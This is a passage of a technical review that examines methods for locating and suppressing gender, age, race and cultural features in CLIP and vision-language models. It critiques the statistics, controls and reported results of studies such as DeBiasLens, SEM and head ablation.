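To find candidate heads, Yasser and colleagues average each head's output over all photographs of an occupation. They then compute the cosine similarity of this average with the text vector for the occupation and with text vectors for "male", "female", "non-binary", "young", "middle" and "older". Each text vector is itself an average over five phrases, such as "Older person", "Elderly" and "Senior". A head becomes a candidate if, for at least one occupation, it meets two conditions:

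$$|S_{d_1}|-|S_{d_2}|>\tau_{\text{gap}},\qquad |S_{\text{occ}}|>\tau_{\text{occ}}$$

S_{d₁} and S_{d₂} are a head's strongest and second-strongest similarities to the demographic texts, and S_occ is its similarity to the occupation. The left-hand condition excludes heads that respond about equally to several groups, and the right-hand condition excludes heads with almost no connection to the occupation.

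The researchers tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair whose heads, when ablated, reduced bias the most without lowering accuracy. The reported reduction is therefore partly a result of choosing the best of many attempts on the same photographs, a risk they acknowledge.

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads behind gender bias in occupations before the later paper, which suggests that it was the first to do so. The researchers take photographs in which the stereotype points to the wrong answer and compare each head's contribution when CLIP gets them wrong and when it gets them right. Heads that matter more in the errors probably carry the stereotype, and heads that matter more in the correct answers probably carry the occupation. The researchers replace the outputs of the stereotype heads with their averages and strengthen the occupation heads. They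 used 25 occupations to choose the heads and 152 others to test them, which avoids the selection problem above. They report worst-group accuracy more than 50% higher than other methods that require no training. However, their two targets are gender and the background of a picture, so the results do not allow a comparison between two social attributes.

### The effect on gender and age bias

Yasser and colleagues tested their heads on 25,416 photographs from FACET, a benchmark of people labeled by occupation, perceived gender and perceived age. CLIP had to choose among 42 occupations and was right 64.30% of the time. To measure bias, the researchers counted how often CLIP predicted each occupation for each group and calculated Cramér's V:

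$$\chi^2=\sum_{g,k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

O_{gk} is the number of people in group g for whom CLIP predicts occupation k, and E_{gk} is the expected number if predictions did not depend on the group. N is the number of photographs, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted occupations. V is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the group and 1 when the relation is as strong as it can be. For example, if CLIP labels 60 of 100 male doctors and 40 of 100 female doctors as doctors, and the rest as nurses, every expected count is 50. Then χ² = 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V = √(8/200) = 0.2. V does not show which group is labeled as doctors more often, so it would also be 0.2 if the counts for men and women were swapped.

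As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, ten times.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Gender V | Age V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 | – |
| Four random heads | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 | – |
| Three age heads | 64.50% | 0.366 | 0.222 |
| Three random heads | 63.87% ± 0.45 | – | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

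(The gender value for the age heads is the baseline minus the change of 0.015 that the paper reports.)

The gender heads lowered gender V by 0.019, while random heads left it unchanged on average. Selection could not easily produce that gap. If the effects of random sets of four heads vary with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 independent sets would lower V by about 0.007 through luck. The evidence for an effect on age is much weaker. The age heads left age V 0.004 below the random average, and by the same calculation, luck could account for about 0.0035. Both luck estimates are rough because the standard deviations come from only ten draws, and they are probably too high because many threshold pairs select the same heads.

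Gender V falls by only 5%, but 0 may not be the right target. The paper doesn't explain how it combines 42 occupations into one V. This V can't be the average over the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, because only the two most biased have a V above 0.3. It probably comes from one table of all the photographs, in which case it also reflects who does which job in the collection. If most of the soldiers in FACET are men, even a perfect classifier would predict "soldier" more often for men, and V would be above 0.

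These results are almost the reverse of those for DeBiasLens, where the age features had a large effect on age skew and the gender features did no better than random ones. The two experiments differ in the model, the component, the way of choosing it and the measure of bias, so they don't contradict each other. But together they make it hard to claim that one attribute is generally easier to isolate in CLIP. Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model encodes age more diffusely than gender, but they leave open whether their text-based ranking fails to find the age heads. The age features in DeBiasLens were chosen using labeled photographs, which may capture visible age better than phrases such as "Grown-up" do.

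### A head selected for both attributes

Head 4 in the last layer, L23H4, is in both the age and gender sets. In the table, ablating the age heads changed gender V by 0.015 and age V by only 0.002. That change in gender V is about four-fifths of the change from ablating the gender heads. Yasser and colleagues attribute most of this effect to L23H4, although they don't report what ablating it alone does to V over all occupations. They also don't report how ablating the gender heads changes age V over all occupations, so the cross-attribute comparison covers only one direction.

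TextSpan, a separate method, supports the link between L23H4 and gender. It searches a list of texts for those that best account for how a head's output varies across images. The researchers added 42 occupations and six demographic groups to a list of 3,497 general descriptions, and the texts TextSpan found for L23H4 included "A photo of a woman" and "Gender male".

The effects in individual occupations show what the head does. In the last column, "full set" means the four gender heads for doctors and craftsmen, and the three age heads for guards.

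| Photographs | CLIP's answer | No ablation | L23H4 ablated | Full set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 179 female doctors | Doctor | 13.4% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| 179 female doctors | Nurse | 78.2% | 60.9% | 55.3% |
| 180 male doctors | Doctor | 37.2% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| 158 female craftsmen | Craftsman | 31.6% | 39.2% | 41.1% |
| 598 male craftsmen | Craftsman | 41.5% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| 159 young guards | Guard | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
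| 460 middle-aged guards | Guard | 69.1% | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| 29 older guards | Guard | 44.8% | 41.4% | 44.8% |

Ablating L23H4 nearly doubled the share of female doctors that CLIP recognized, an increase of 23 photographs, and hardly affected male doctors. The ablation also lowered V among doctors from 0.399 to 0.237, while ablating all four gender heads lowered it to 0.212. Yasser and colleagues conclude that L23H4 accounts for 87% of the reduction, but that share depends on the order in which we count the heads. Ablating the heads one at a time lowers V by a total of 0.246, compared with 0.187 when all four are ablated together, so their effects overlap. If we counted the other three first and assumed that their effects add up, L23H4 would account for only about 55% of the reduction.

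Among craftsmen, the gap between men and women closed because CLIP recognized about 12 more of the women but about 17 fewer of the men, so it made slightly more mistakes overall.

Age bias among guards rose from V = 0.238 to 0.252 when the researchers ablated L23H4. They see this as evidence that the head carries information about more than one attribute. The evidence is weak because the fall in recognition of older guards, from 44.8% to 41.4%, is a difference of one photograph, and the fall for middle-aged guards is about seven photographs. The researchers also ran no random control for this occupation. Their ranking procedure selected L23H4 for both attributes, which is stronger evidence of overlap.

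### Why a lower score for one occupation can cost another

Ablating the four gender heads raised accuracy on doctors by 7.6 points and lowered it on nurses by 5.4 points. The heads push photographs of women toward "nurse", so removing them corrects some errors on female doctors but causes some on female nurses. Without ablation, CLIP recognized 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male nurses, so part of its accuracy on nurses came from using gender as a clue.

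Across the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, accuracy rose in 11, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 58.7%. The intervention therefore preserved general ability, whereas full SAE reconstruction in CLIP's image encoder did not.

Yasser and colleagues present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it. Removing a head that pushes predictions toward one group can leave the model biased toward another, and V would not show that the favored group had changed. Mean ablation also removes everything that varies in a head's output. If L23H4 carries gender along one direction and age along another, removing only the gender direction might leave the age information intact, but Yasser and colleagues didn't test this.

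### Scaling features of the text vector

SEM, the method of Guimard and colleagues, changes the vector of the search phrase and leaves the image encoder alone. This takes little compute, because a search has one phrase and perhaps millions of pictures. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on 8.5 million image captions. SEM gives every feature a bias score and a content score that depends on the query, whereas DeBiasLens switches off a fixed set of features.

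The content score S_con is the share of 328 varied, neutral prompts, such as "A rocky canyon carved by a river", for which the feature is less active than it is for the query. The bias score uses 20 prompts for each group, such as "A portrait of a man". For group c, S_gen is the share of neutral prompts that activate the feature less than the group's prompts typically do. S_spec is the same share among the prompts for the other groups. The bias score is then

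$$S_{\text{bias}}(j)=\max_c\,\min\!\big(S^c_{\text{gen}}(j),\,S^c_{\text{spec}}(j)\big)$$

The minimum requires the feature to be both strongly active for a group and specific to it. A feature that responds to any person would get a high S_gen but a low S_spec. The two scores determine a scaling factor M_j, and SEM uses it to move the feature's value h_j toward or away from its median m_j over the neutral prompts:

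$$M_j=\big(1+S_{\text{con}}(j)-S_{\text{bias}}(j)\big)^2,\qquad h'_j=m_j+M_j\,(h_j-m_j)$$

The SAE's decoder then turns the new values into a text vector. An invented example for "A photo of a doctor" shows the formula's effect with the content score and without it, when M_j = (1 − S_bias)².

| Feature | Content score | Bias score | M | M without the content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
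| Male gender, clearly active | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| Male gender, barely active | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |

If "doctor" activates a feature for men more than most neutral prompts do, that feature gets a high content score, and SEM leaves its value unchanged. It still loses influence, because the medicine feature grows to 3.61 times its original size and cosine similarity depends only on the vector's direction. Relative to medicine, the gender feature keeps about 28% of its weight (taking both medians as zero). SEM therefore reduces gender's influence more by amplifying content than by deleting gender. A feature that carries both medicine and male gender would get the same scores as the clearly active gender feature, so it would also keep its old value. Without the content score, it would almost disappear.

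This fits what happened when Guimard and colleagues removed the content score. They tested a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/16) and a larger one (ViT-L/14@336) on Waterbirds, where the model must tell water birds from land birds despite misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 62.4% to 44.5% in the larger model and from 43.3% to 8.1% in the smaller one. Features for water and land evidently help CLIP recognize the birds, so suppressing them as bias also removes information it uses to classify them. For hair-color searches on CelebA, the share of correct results fell from 72.9% to 64.1% in the smaller model and from 69.9% to 54.5% in the larger one. But in the test for gender bias in classifying blond hair, the smaller model's worst-group accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.0%.

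### How far the text features separate occupation from gender and race

The separation score that Guimard and colleagues report depends on how accurately a classifier can predict gender or race from a profession classifier's output scores. With acc_{b←p} for that accuracy, acc_b for the accuracy of a classifier that uses the features directly, and chance for random guessing, the score, which they call the disentanglement score, is

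$$D=1-\frac{\text{acc}_{b\leftarrow p}-\text{chance}}{\text{acc}_b-\text{chance}}$$

The accuracies that they publish give these values:

| Model and attribute | Accuracy from profession scores, CLIP | Same, SAE features | D, CLIP | D, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, gender | 92.3% | 80.0% | 15% | 40% |
| ViT-B/16, race | 95.7% | 75.5% | 5% | 29% |
| ViT-L/14@336, gender | 85.2% | 74.8% | 30% | 50% |
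| ViT-L/14@336, race | 94.9% | 71.0% | 6% | 34% |

Race has the larger relative gain because its baseline is near zero. The absolute gains are similar, and race remains less well separated than gender. Even in the best case, the profession scores reveal half of the recoverable information about gender. The test also uses sentences that name the group, such as "A photo of a female doctor", and separating two words in a sentence may be easier than separating a stereotype from a neutral phrase. Some of the gain may also come from the length of the vector, because a classifier with 16,384 inputs can more easily find a combination that ignores gender than one using a CLIP vector, which has far fewer.

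### Comparison with orthogonal projection

Orthogonal projection is the standard simple alternative. It finds a direction u for an attribute and removes the part of the vector z that lies along it:

$$z'=z-\frac{\langle z,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u$$

Guimard and colleagues compared SEM with projection on 100 professions, each in a male, a female and a neutral version. They measured content preservation as the average cosine similarity between the changed vector for, say, "female doctor" and the original vector for "doctor". SEM scored 0.878 and projection 0.415. They measured bias neutralization as the similarity between the male and female versions after the change. Unmodified CLIP scored 0.956, SEM 0.974 and projection 0.916, so projection left the two versions further apart than they were in unmodified CLIP.

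A content score of 0.415 is very low for a method that is supposed to remove only gender. If the removed direction holds a share a² of a vector's squared length, the remaining vector has a cosine of √(1 − a²) with the original, so a cosine of 0.415 would mean that the removed part held about 83% of the squared length. Prompts such as "a photo of a man" share most of their wording with every other prompt, so the removed directions may have included much more than gender. The comparison also favored SEM somewhat, because for this test the researchers calculated SEM's content score from the neutral profession prompt, the same phrase they measured preservation against.

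Neither method was reliably better in image search. The table gives MaxSkew, multiplied by 100, for FairFace searches such as "a photo of a criminal".

| Text vector | Race, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 | Gender, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.5 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 32.6 |
| Orthogonal projection | 81.8 | 52.1 | 78.3 | 16.4 |
| SEM with bias prompts | 74.9 | 27.7 | 70.6 | 29.8 |
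| The same without the content score | 73.8 | 28.8 | 87.7 | 34.3 |
| SEM with paraphrases, no bias prompts | 69.1 | 26.8 | 62.4 | 32.8 |
| Paraphrases rebuilt by the SAE, no scaling | 65.9 | 24.3 | 57.3 | 28.8 |
| Paraphrases only, no SAE | 66.9 | 32.5 | 62.6 | 26.2 |

Projection made gender skew much worse in the smaller model and halved it in the larger one. SEM with bias prompts modestly lowered all four scores. On UTKFace, another face dataset, it raised two of the four scores, lowered one and left one about the same. Without the content score, suppressing race features in the larger model increased race skew to 87.7, higher than in unmodified CLIP.

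The last three rows come from a version of SEM that doesn't use bias prompts. It takes the median over several rewordings of the query and scales features by their content score alone. Skew was lower in every column without the scaling. Most of the fall in race skew came from rewording the query, and on ViT-B/16 most of the fall in gender skew came from passing the result through the SAE. As with DeBiasLens, a fall in skew is poor evidence that a method chose the right features. Scaling did help classification, raising the larger model's worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 74.5% on CelebA and from 35.7% to 52.3% on Waterbirds. For the version with bias prompts, Guimard and colleagues did not run the corresponding control, which would rebuild the original query without scaling.

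The choice of which direction to project out also matters on the image side. Gender skew on CelebA was 29.4 for unmodified CLIP, 23.5 when Bărbălau and colleagues built their gender direction from the SAE's encoder weights, and 29.9 when they built it from the decoder weights. Zeroing a feature removes its decoder vector, so this result casts some doubt on zeroing as a way to remove what the feature detects.

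### Gender and race together

SEM's experiments cover race and gender, but not age, and never target one attribute while measuring another. The race scores come from runs with race prompts and the gender scores from runs with gender prompts, so they don't show whether suppressing gender features changes the racial make-up of the results.

The version without bias prompts comes closest, because both scores come from a single change to the query. In the larger model, it lowered race skew from 79.8 to 62.4 and left gender skew at about 33. So race can shift in the text vector without gender shifting, but this version targets neither attribute, so the result doesn't show that one could choose which to shift.

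The bias score could in principle protect other attributes, but it compares each group only with the other groups in the list of bias prompts, which covers one attribute at a time. If the list also contained prompts about older and younger people, a feature that responded to both "man" and "older person" would get a lower S_spec, and SEM would suppress it less.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a related idea to image generators, many of which use a CLIP text encoder. It trains an SAE on short biographies, finds a direction for gender among the features, and shifts the prompt away from it. The biographies have labels only for occupation and two genders, so they can't be used to test age or race.

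### How many neurons and features control a concept

All these methods assume that changing a component changes the concept it seems to represent. The steering tests by Joseph and colleagues, in which they set one neuron or SAE feature to a fixed high value, show how often this holds in CLIP's image encoder. With P_i(v) for the probability of word v for picture i and P̃_i(v) for the probability after the change, their steerability score amounts to

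$$S_f=\sum_v\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

A feature scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words. The threshold was 0.10, so a feature can count as "steerable" while promoting up to ten words equally.

In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of components passed, and the proportion was similar for neurons and SAE features, so an individual feature is no more likely than a neuron to be a good control. A layer has 768 neurons and the SAE has 49,152 features, so that is roughly 77 to 115 neurons and 4,900 to 7,400 features.

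Joseph and colleagues also tested how removing features for one attribute affects classification of another. CLIP classified the gender of people in CelebA, where hair color is a misleading clue. They selected features that were more active for blond people than for others, set those features to zero in one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on gender.

| Components set to zero | Best worst-group accuracy, strict rule | Best worst-group accuracy, relaxed rule |
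|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Selected SAE features | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Random SAE features | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% |

The strict rule chose features that improved both overall and worst-group accuracy on separate validation pictures. The relaxed rule allowed other groups to lose up to four points. Neither random features nor neurons came close to matching the selected SAE features. The published percentages move in steps of 1/180, so the worst group probably has 180 pictures, and the improvement under the strict rule amounts to six of them. That improvement is also the best result from 12 layers and several SAEs. Still, the selected features helped in most layers and random features helped in none under the strict rule.

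Zeroing hair-color features improved gender classification because CLIP was using hair color to judge gender. The researchers wanted this effect, but it would count as spillover if the goal had been to remove hair color and leave everything else alone.

Later work is less favorable to SAE features. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 65,536 features from a larger CLIP encoder. They labeled each feature based on the images that activate it and scored how well the label fit. Then they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. They defined steerability as the similarity between that word and the label.

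| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

The cutoffs are the average scores, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 10% to 15% above. Of the features with a clear label, 49% had high steerability, compared with 41% of those without one. A clear label is therefore only slight evidence that a feature controls the concept in its label.

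The SAE had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet, although its training pictures came from ImageNet. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore delete the least useful features and add units trained on a list of concepts chosen by the user. On average, this raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. One could add units for gender, age and race in the same way, but training a unit to match "older person" doesn't stop it from also responding to men.

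Forcing a feature to a high value is a harsher change than switching it off. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a CLIP encoder with sparse features built in and connects it to a language model. Suppressing the most active features for a concept removed that concept from the model's answers. Boosting features for a new concept also worked, but at high strengths the risk of corrupted output rose sharply with the number of features changed. Steerability scores from strong boosts therefore may not reliably predict the effect of setting the same features to zero.

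## Do the effects stay confined in models that answer questions about images?

In a generative VLM, a change to the image encoder affects the answer through a language model, which also relies on what it learned from text. An and colleagues tested whether DeBiasLens stays specific here by attaching an SAE to the image encoder of InternVL2-8B. They switched off gender features and age features in separate runs and asked the model questions about both attributes. In several setups, switching off the gender features helped more with age questions than switching off the age features did.

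### Questions about two people

The questions come from SBBench, which pairs photographs from the web with multiple-choice questions adapted from BBQ. Each photograph in the gender set shows a man and a woman, and each in the age set shows a young person and an old person. A question might ask which of the two is bad with computers. Neither the picture nor the text settles this, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". Without intervention, InternVL2-8B was right on 83.83% of the gender questions and 43.11% of the age questions.

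An and colleagues varied both the images used to train the SAE and those used to select features. Besides FairFace, they used two small synthetic sets, made by using an image-editing model to remove all but one person from each of SBBench's synthetic pictures. SB-Syn keeps the background, while SB-Syn-Crop zooms in on the face. Each has 206 to 511 pictures per attribute, compared with 86,744 in FairFace. The mixing weight α was 0.6 except in the last row.

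| SAE training images | Images for selecting features | Gender questions, gender features off | Gender questions, age features off | Age questions, gender features off | Age questions, age features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-Syn | SB-Syn | 84.32% | 84.84% | 44.59% | 45.30% |
| SB-Syn-Crop | SB-Syn-Crop | 84.71% | 84.51% | 45.55% | 44.13% |
| FairFace | SB-Syn | 86.32% | 84.64% | 47.17% | 45.55% |
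| FairFace | SB-Syn-Crop | 86.49% | 84.74% | 47.21% | 44.77% |
| FairFace | FairFace | 86.68% | 86.60% | 47.52% | 47.52% |
| FairFace | FairFace (α = 1.0) | 87.87% | 87.87% | 48.51% | 48.51% |

If the features were isolated, the gender features would do better on gender questions and the age features on age questions, but no row of the results shows this pattern. Whenever An and colleagues selected features on synthetic pictures, one set did better on both kinds of question. The age features did better when SB-Syn was used for both training and selection, and the gender features did better in the other three cases. With FairFace for training and SB-Syn-Crop for selection, the gender features led by 1.75 points on gender questions and 2.44 points on age questions.

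These scores come from a program that matches the model's response to the options by fixed rules. An and colleagues also had another language model, Phi-4-14B, judge the responses. The scores changed, but in each of the four cases with synthetic pictures, the same set of features still did best on both kinds of question. Some gaps are small, such as the 0.20 points on gender questions when SB-Syn-Crop was used for both purposes, which is about six questions if each picture has one.

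The paper gives conflicting counts for SB-Syn-Crop. Its text lists 406 pictures for age and 511 for gender, but its table of datasets lists the reverse. The text is probably wrong, because the table's percentages match its counts. Even if the labels had been swapped in the experiment, one set of features would still have helped more with both attributes.

### Identical results for different features

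When An and colleagues selected features on FairFace, the gender and age features gave almost the same results. Across two kinds of question, two mixing weights and two ways of grading, seven of the eight pairs of results are identical to two decimal places, and the other pair differs by 0.08 points. They repeat the age-feature results unchanged in the supplement to the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026.

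The simplest explanation is a reporting error, such as copying rows from one table to the other. Another is that the SAE's reconstruction error causes nearly all of the change, so it hardly matters which features are turned off. This seems to happen with gender skew in CLIP.

The other rows make the second explanation less likely. If An and colleagues used the same FairFace SAE throughout, the reconstruction term was the same in all the runs with α = 0.6. Yet accuracy in those runs ranged from 84.64% to 86.68% on gender questions and from 44.77% to 47.52% on age questions. So the choice of features did matter when the researchers selected them using synthetic pictures. Reconstruction could explain the identical rows only if the features selected on FairFace did almost nothing, even though FairFace is the largest and most varied of the three sets.

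The pattern across mixing weights also suggests an error. The effect of the selected features grows with the mixing weight α, so the gender and age results should differ more at α = 1.0 than at 0.6, but they differ only at 0.6. A run with every feature left on would help settle the question. The SBBench tests also include no run with random features, so even the gains with synthetic pictures lack a control.

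### A general shift toward "cannot be determined"

An and colleagues conclude that the features are disentangled but that their effects can spread across demographic groups, especially in larger models. The results show effects on both attributes, but they don't show that size is the reason, because the study compares one CLIP model with one generative model, which also differ in training, task and how bias was measured.

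The scores could also rise together without the effect spreading from one attribute to the other. The right answer to these ambiguous questions is always "cannot be determined", so accuracy is how often the model gives that answer. Anything that made the model generally more likely to give it would raise both scores, whether or not it affected how the model represents gender or age.

The published numbers allow a rough test. Suppose an intervention multiplies the odds of "cannot be determined" by the same factor r for every kind of question. With p for accuracy before the intervention and p′ for accuracy afterwards,

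$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=r\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the age features selected on SB-Syn-Crop with the FairFace SAE, r = 1.07 predicts 84.7% on gender questions and 44.8% on age questions, which match the measured values. For the gender features selected the same way, r = 1.2 predicts 86.2% and 47.6%, within half a point of the measured 86.49% and 47.21%. A single value of r per intervention therefore reproduces the results closely. This would mean that the gender features caused a stronger general shift than the age features, and that neither set had a clear effect on its own attribute beyond that shift. The fit doesn't prove this, since two separate effects could happen to have similar sizes.

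In one example, An and colleagues asked InternVL2 whether accountant would be a better fit for the person in a picture. DeBiasLens raised the probability of "unsure" from 31.3% to 63.2% and lowered that of "no" from 68.3% to 36.0%. The probability of "yes" was below 1% both with and without it, so the main effect was to make the model less likely to give a definite answer.

Testing the model on BBQ's disambiguated questions would distinguish the two explanations. These questions include the information needed to answer them, which might be that the younger person couldn't turn on the computer. Accuracy on them should hold steady or improve if the intervention reduces only reliance on stereotypes, but fall if it makes the model more hesitant in general. Researchers could also ask the model ambiguous questions unrelated to people, such as what is inside a closed box. An and colleagues report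 neither test.

More hesitation can still be useful in a system that should avoid guessing about people. But a company could probably get a similar result by instructing the model to say when it can't tell, and these scores don't show that switching off gender features removes age bias.

### Fewer differences between men and women

The second test of generative models, VLAGenderBias, uses 5,000 pictures of one person each. The prompts cover the person's occupation, traits and skills, such as whether they can work under pressure. The score is the gender disproportion rate, the share of prompts for which the probability of "yes" differs significantly between pictures of men and pictures of women. An and colleagues report that DeBiasLens reduced this rate by 40% to 50% in InternVL2-8B at α = 0.6.

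For LLaVA-1.5-7B they publish the rates by type of prompt. The rates fit 40 occupations, 20 traits, 24 gendered traits and 21 skills, which gives the following numbers of prompts with a significant difference:

| Prompts | Unmodified | α = 0.6 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations (40) | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Traits (20) | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Gendered traits (24) | 18 | 13 | 14 |
| Skills (21) | 15 | 13 | 6 |
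| All (105) | 61 | 50 | 40 |

At the usual setting, the total fell by 18%, much less than in InternVL2. The difference stopped being significant for only one occupation. Full replacement helped mainly with skills and occupations, but it slightly increased the number of gendered traits.

This measure is also sensitive to general hesitation. Suppose a model says "yes" for 60% of 200 men and 50% of 200 women, a difference that is just significant at the 5% level. If half of all the "yes" answers turn into "unsure", the rates become 30% and 25%. The difference is no longer significant, so the prompt drops out of the count, even though men are still 1.2 times as likely as women to get a "yes". To rule this out, researchers could report the ratio between the groups and the share of "unsure" answers along with the rate.

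VLAGenderBias has labels only for gender, so the reduction doesn't show whether the effects spill over to age or race. An and colleagues also didn't publish a run with random features, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from reconstruction error.

### What happens to general ability

An and colleagues measured general ability on three benchmarks with the gender features set to zero. MME has separate scores for perception and reasoning, MMMU consists of college-level questions about images, and SEED-Bench-2 is a broad multiple-choice test. The last column gives results for InternVL2 with its gender features set to negative values instead.

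| Test | LLaVA, unmodified | LLaVA, α = 0.6 | LLaVA, α = 1.0 | InternVL2, unmodified | InternVL2, α = 0.6 | InternVL2, α = 1.0 | InternVL2, negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1,205 | 1,188 | 931 | 1,647 | 1,617 | 1,562 | 524 |
| MME reasoning | 235 | 266 | 222 | 537 | 478 | 401 | 224 |
| MMMU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| SEED-Bench-2 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

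Full replacement lowered LLaVA's perception score by 23% and its reasoning score by 6%, while InternVL2's scores fell by 5% and 25%, respectively. The losses were smaller at α = 0.6, although InternVL2 still lost 11% of its reasoning score. Some of these changes are within the noise of the tests. For example, LLaVA's total MME score was 4% higher at α = 0.4 than in the unmodified model.

InternVL2 reached its highest SBBench accuracy at α = 1.0, where it also lost a quarter of its reasoning score. A model that interprets images less accurately may also respond more often that a question can't be answered, so this damage could account for some of the accuracy gain. An and colleagues combine the reduction in bias and the loss of ability into a trade-off score, where higher is better. DeBiasLens scores 1.54 at α = 0.6 and 1.60 at α = 1.0, so the more damaging setting also ranks higher on this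 score. The lighter of two pruning methods, which remove some of the model's weights, scores 1.53.

Most of InternVL2's drop in score doesn't depend on how many gender features are switched off. At α = 1.0, switching off every feature that passed the selection threshold lowered its perception score by 97 points and its reasoning score by 156. Switching off only the top feature for each gender lowered them by 85 and 136, about 87% as much. Reconstruction error probably accounts for most of that drop.

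MME's format helps explain the collapse with negative values. The test asks two yes-or-no questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no". It has ten perception tasks and four reasoning tasks, and a model that always gave the same answer would get 50 points on each, for totals of 500 and 200. InternVL2's scores of 524 and 224 are close to these totals, as expected from a model that no longer uses the picture. Such a model would also have almost no gender disproportion.

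### Neurons tied to one culture

A study of cultural knowledge gives better evidence of isolation in generative VLMs. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) searched the ordinary neurons in the language-model part of three VLMs for ones sensitive to particular cultures. They used CVQA, a set of questions about pictures from many countries, such as when people typically eat the sweet in a photograph. They grouped the questions into 25 cultures by country and language, and kept them all in English to avoid selecting neurons sensitive to a language instead of a culture.

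For each neuron, they calculated the share of tokens on which it is active for each culture, using only questions that the model answered correctly. Their selection method, ConAct, takes the difference between the highest share P⁽¹⁾ and the second highest P⁽²⁾:

$$\text{ConAct}=P^{(1)}-P^{(2)}$$

A neuron that is active on 30% of tokens for Japan and 12% for the next-highest culture scores 0.18, the gap between the two, and can be selected only for Japan. One that is active on 30% for Japan and 29% for South Korea scores 0.01. The DeBiasLens rule does not take the size of this gap into account.

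The researchers switched off the top 1% of neurons for one culture at a time (about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). They then tested the model on new questions about that culture and the others. As a control, they switched off a random 1% of neurons. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Accuracy, same culture | Accuracy, other cultures | Accuracy, random neurons | Answers changed, same culture | Answers changed, other cultures | Answers changed, random neurons |
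|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 | 12.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 | 13.0% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 | 9.6% | 7.6% | 7.0% |

In Qwen, the neurons selected for a culture changed about three times as many answers for that culture as for others, and they changed answers for other cultures no more than random neurons did. This comes close to isolating one culture. Pangea showed a similar but weaker pattern. In LLaVA, the effect on the selected culture was only slightly larger than the effect on others.

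The selection method made a large difference. Intervening on neurons chosen by an entropy-based method much like the one in MMNeuron lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 4.43 points on questions about the culture they were chosen for and 4.44 points on questions about other cultures, so the neurons weren't specific to that culture. Choosing the most active neurons instead changed about 17% of Qwen's answers, both for the same culture and for others. If one method fails to isolate a concept, the model may therefore still have more specific neurons.

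Isolation was also worse between related cultures. Among seven Spanish-speaking countries, switching off the neurons for Chile changed 12.0% of the answers about Chile, and the figure for Uruguay was 11.4%. But switching off one country's neurons often changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another. For six language groups in India, the effects on accuracy were mixed. Switching off the neurons for Marathi raised accuracy on questions about that group by 4 points, or only four questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the selected neurons carry misleading cues, so removing them can help.

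Cultures in this study are mutually exclusive, like the age groups in FairFace. Each question belongs to one culture, such as Japan or Brazil, whereas a person in a photograph has a gender, an age and a race at the same time. The experiment shows that some VLMs have neurons that matter more for one group than for another within the same attribute, but it doesn't test whether the neurons for Japan also influence answers about gender or age. It also measures lost knowledge, which may be easier to localize than a stereotype.

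### Neurons shared between tasks

Selecting the neurons with the largest effect on a target may make it harder to find neurons specific to that target. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) looked for the neurons that matter most for four tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B: answering questions, reading text in images, writing captions and matching images with text. They used the same images for every task and changed only the instruction, so differences between tasks couldn't come from the images.

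Their method, HONES, starts by finding the attention heads that matter for a task. It replaces the output of one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and measures how much performance falls. It then scores each neuron by how much it pushes the model toward the correct answer, and by how much of that push disappears when one of the important heads is replaced. With c_i for the neuron's normal contribution to the correct answer and c_i^(h) for its contribution without head h, the score is

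$$I_i=\sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;c_i-c_i^{(h)})\big]$$
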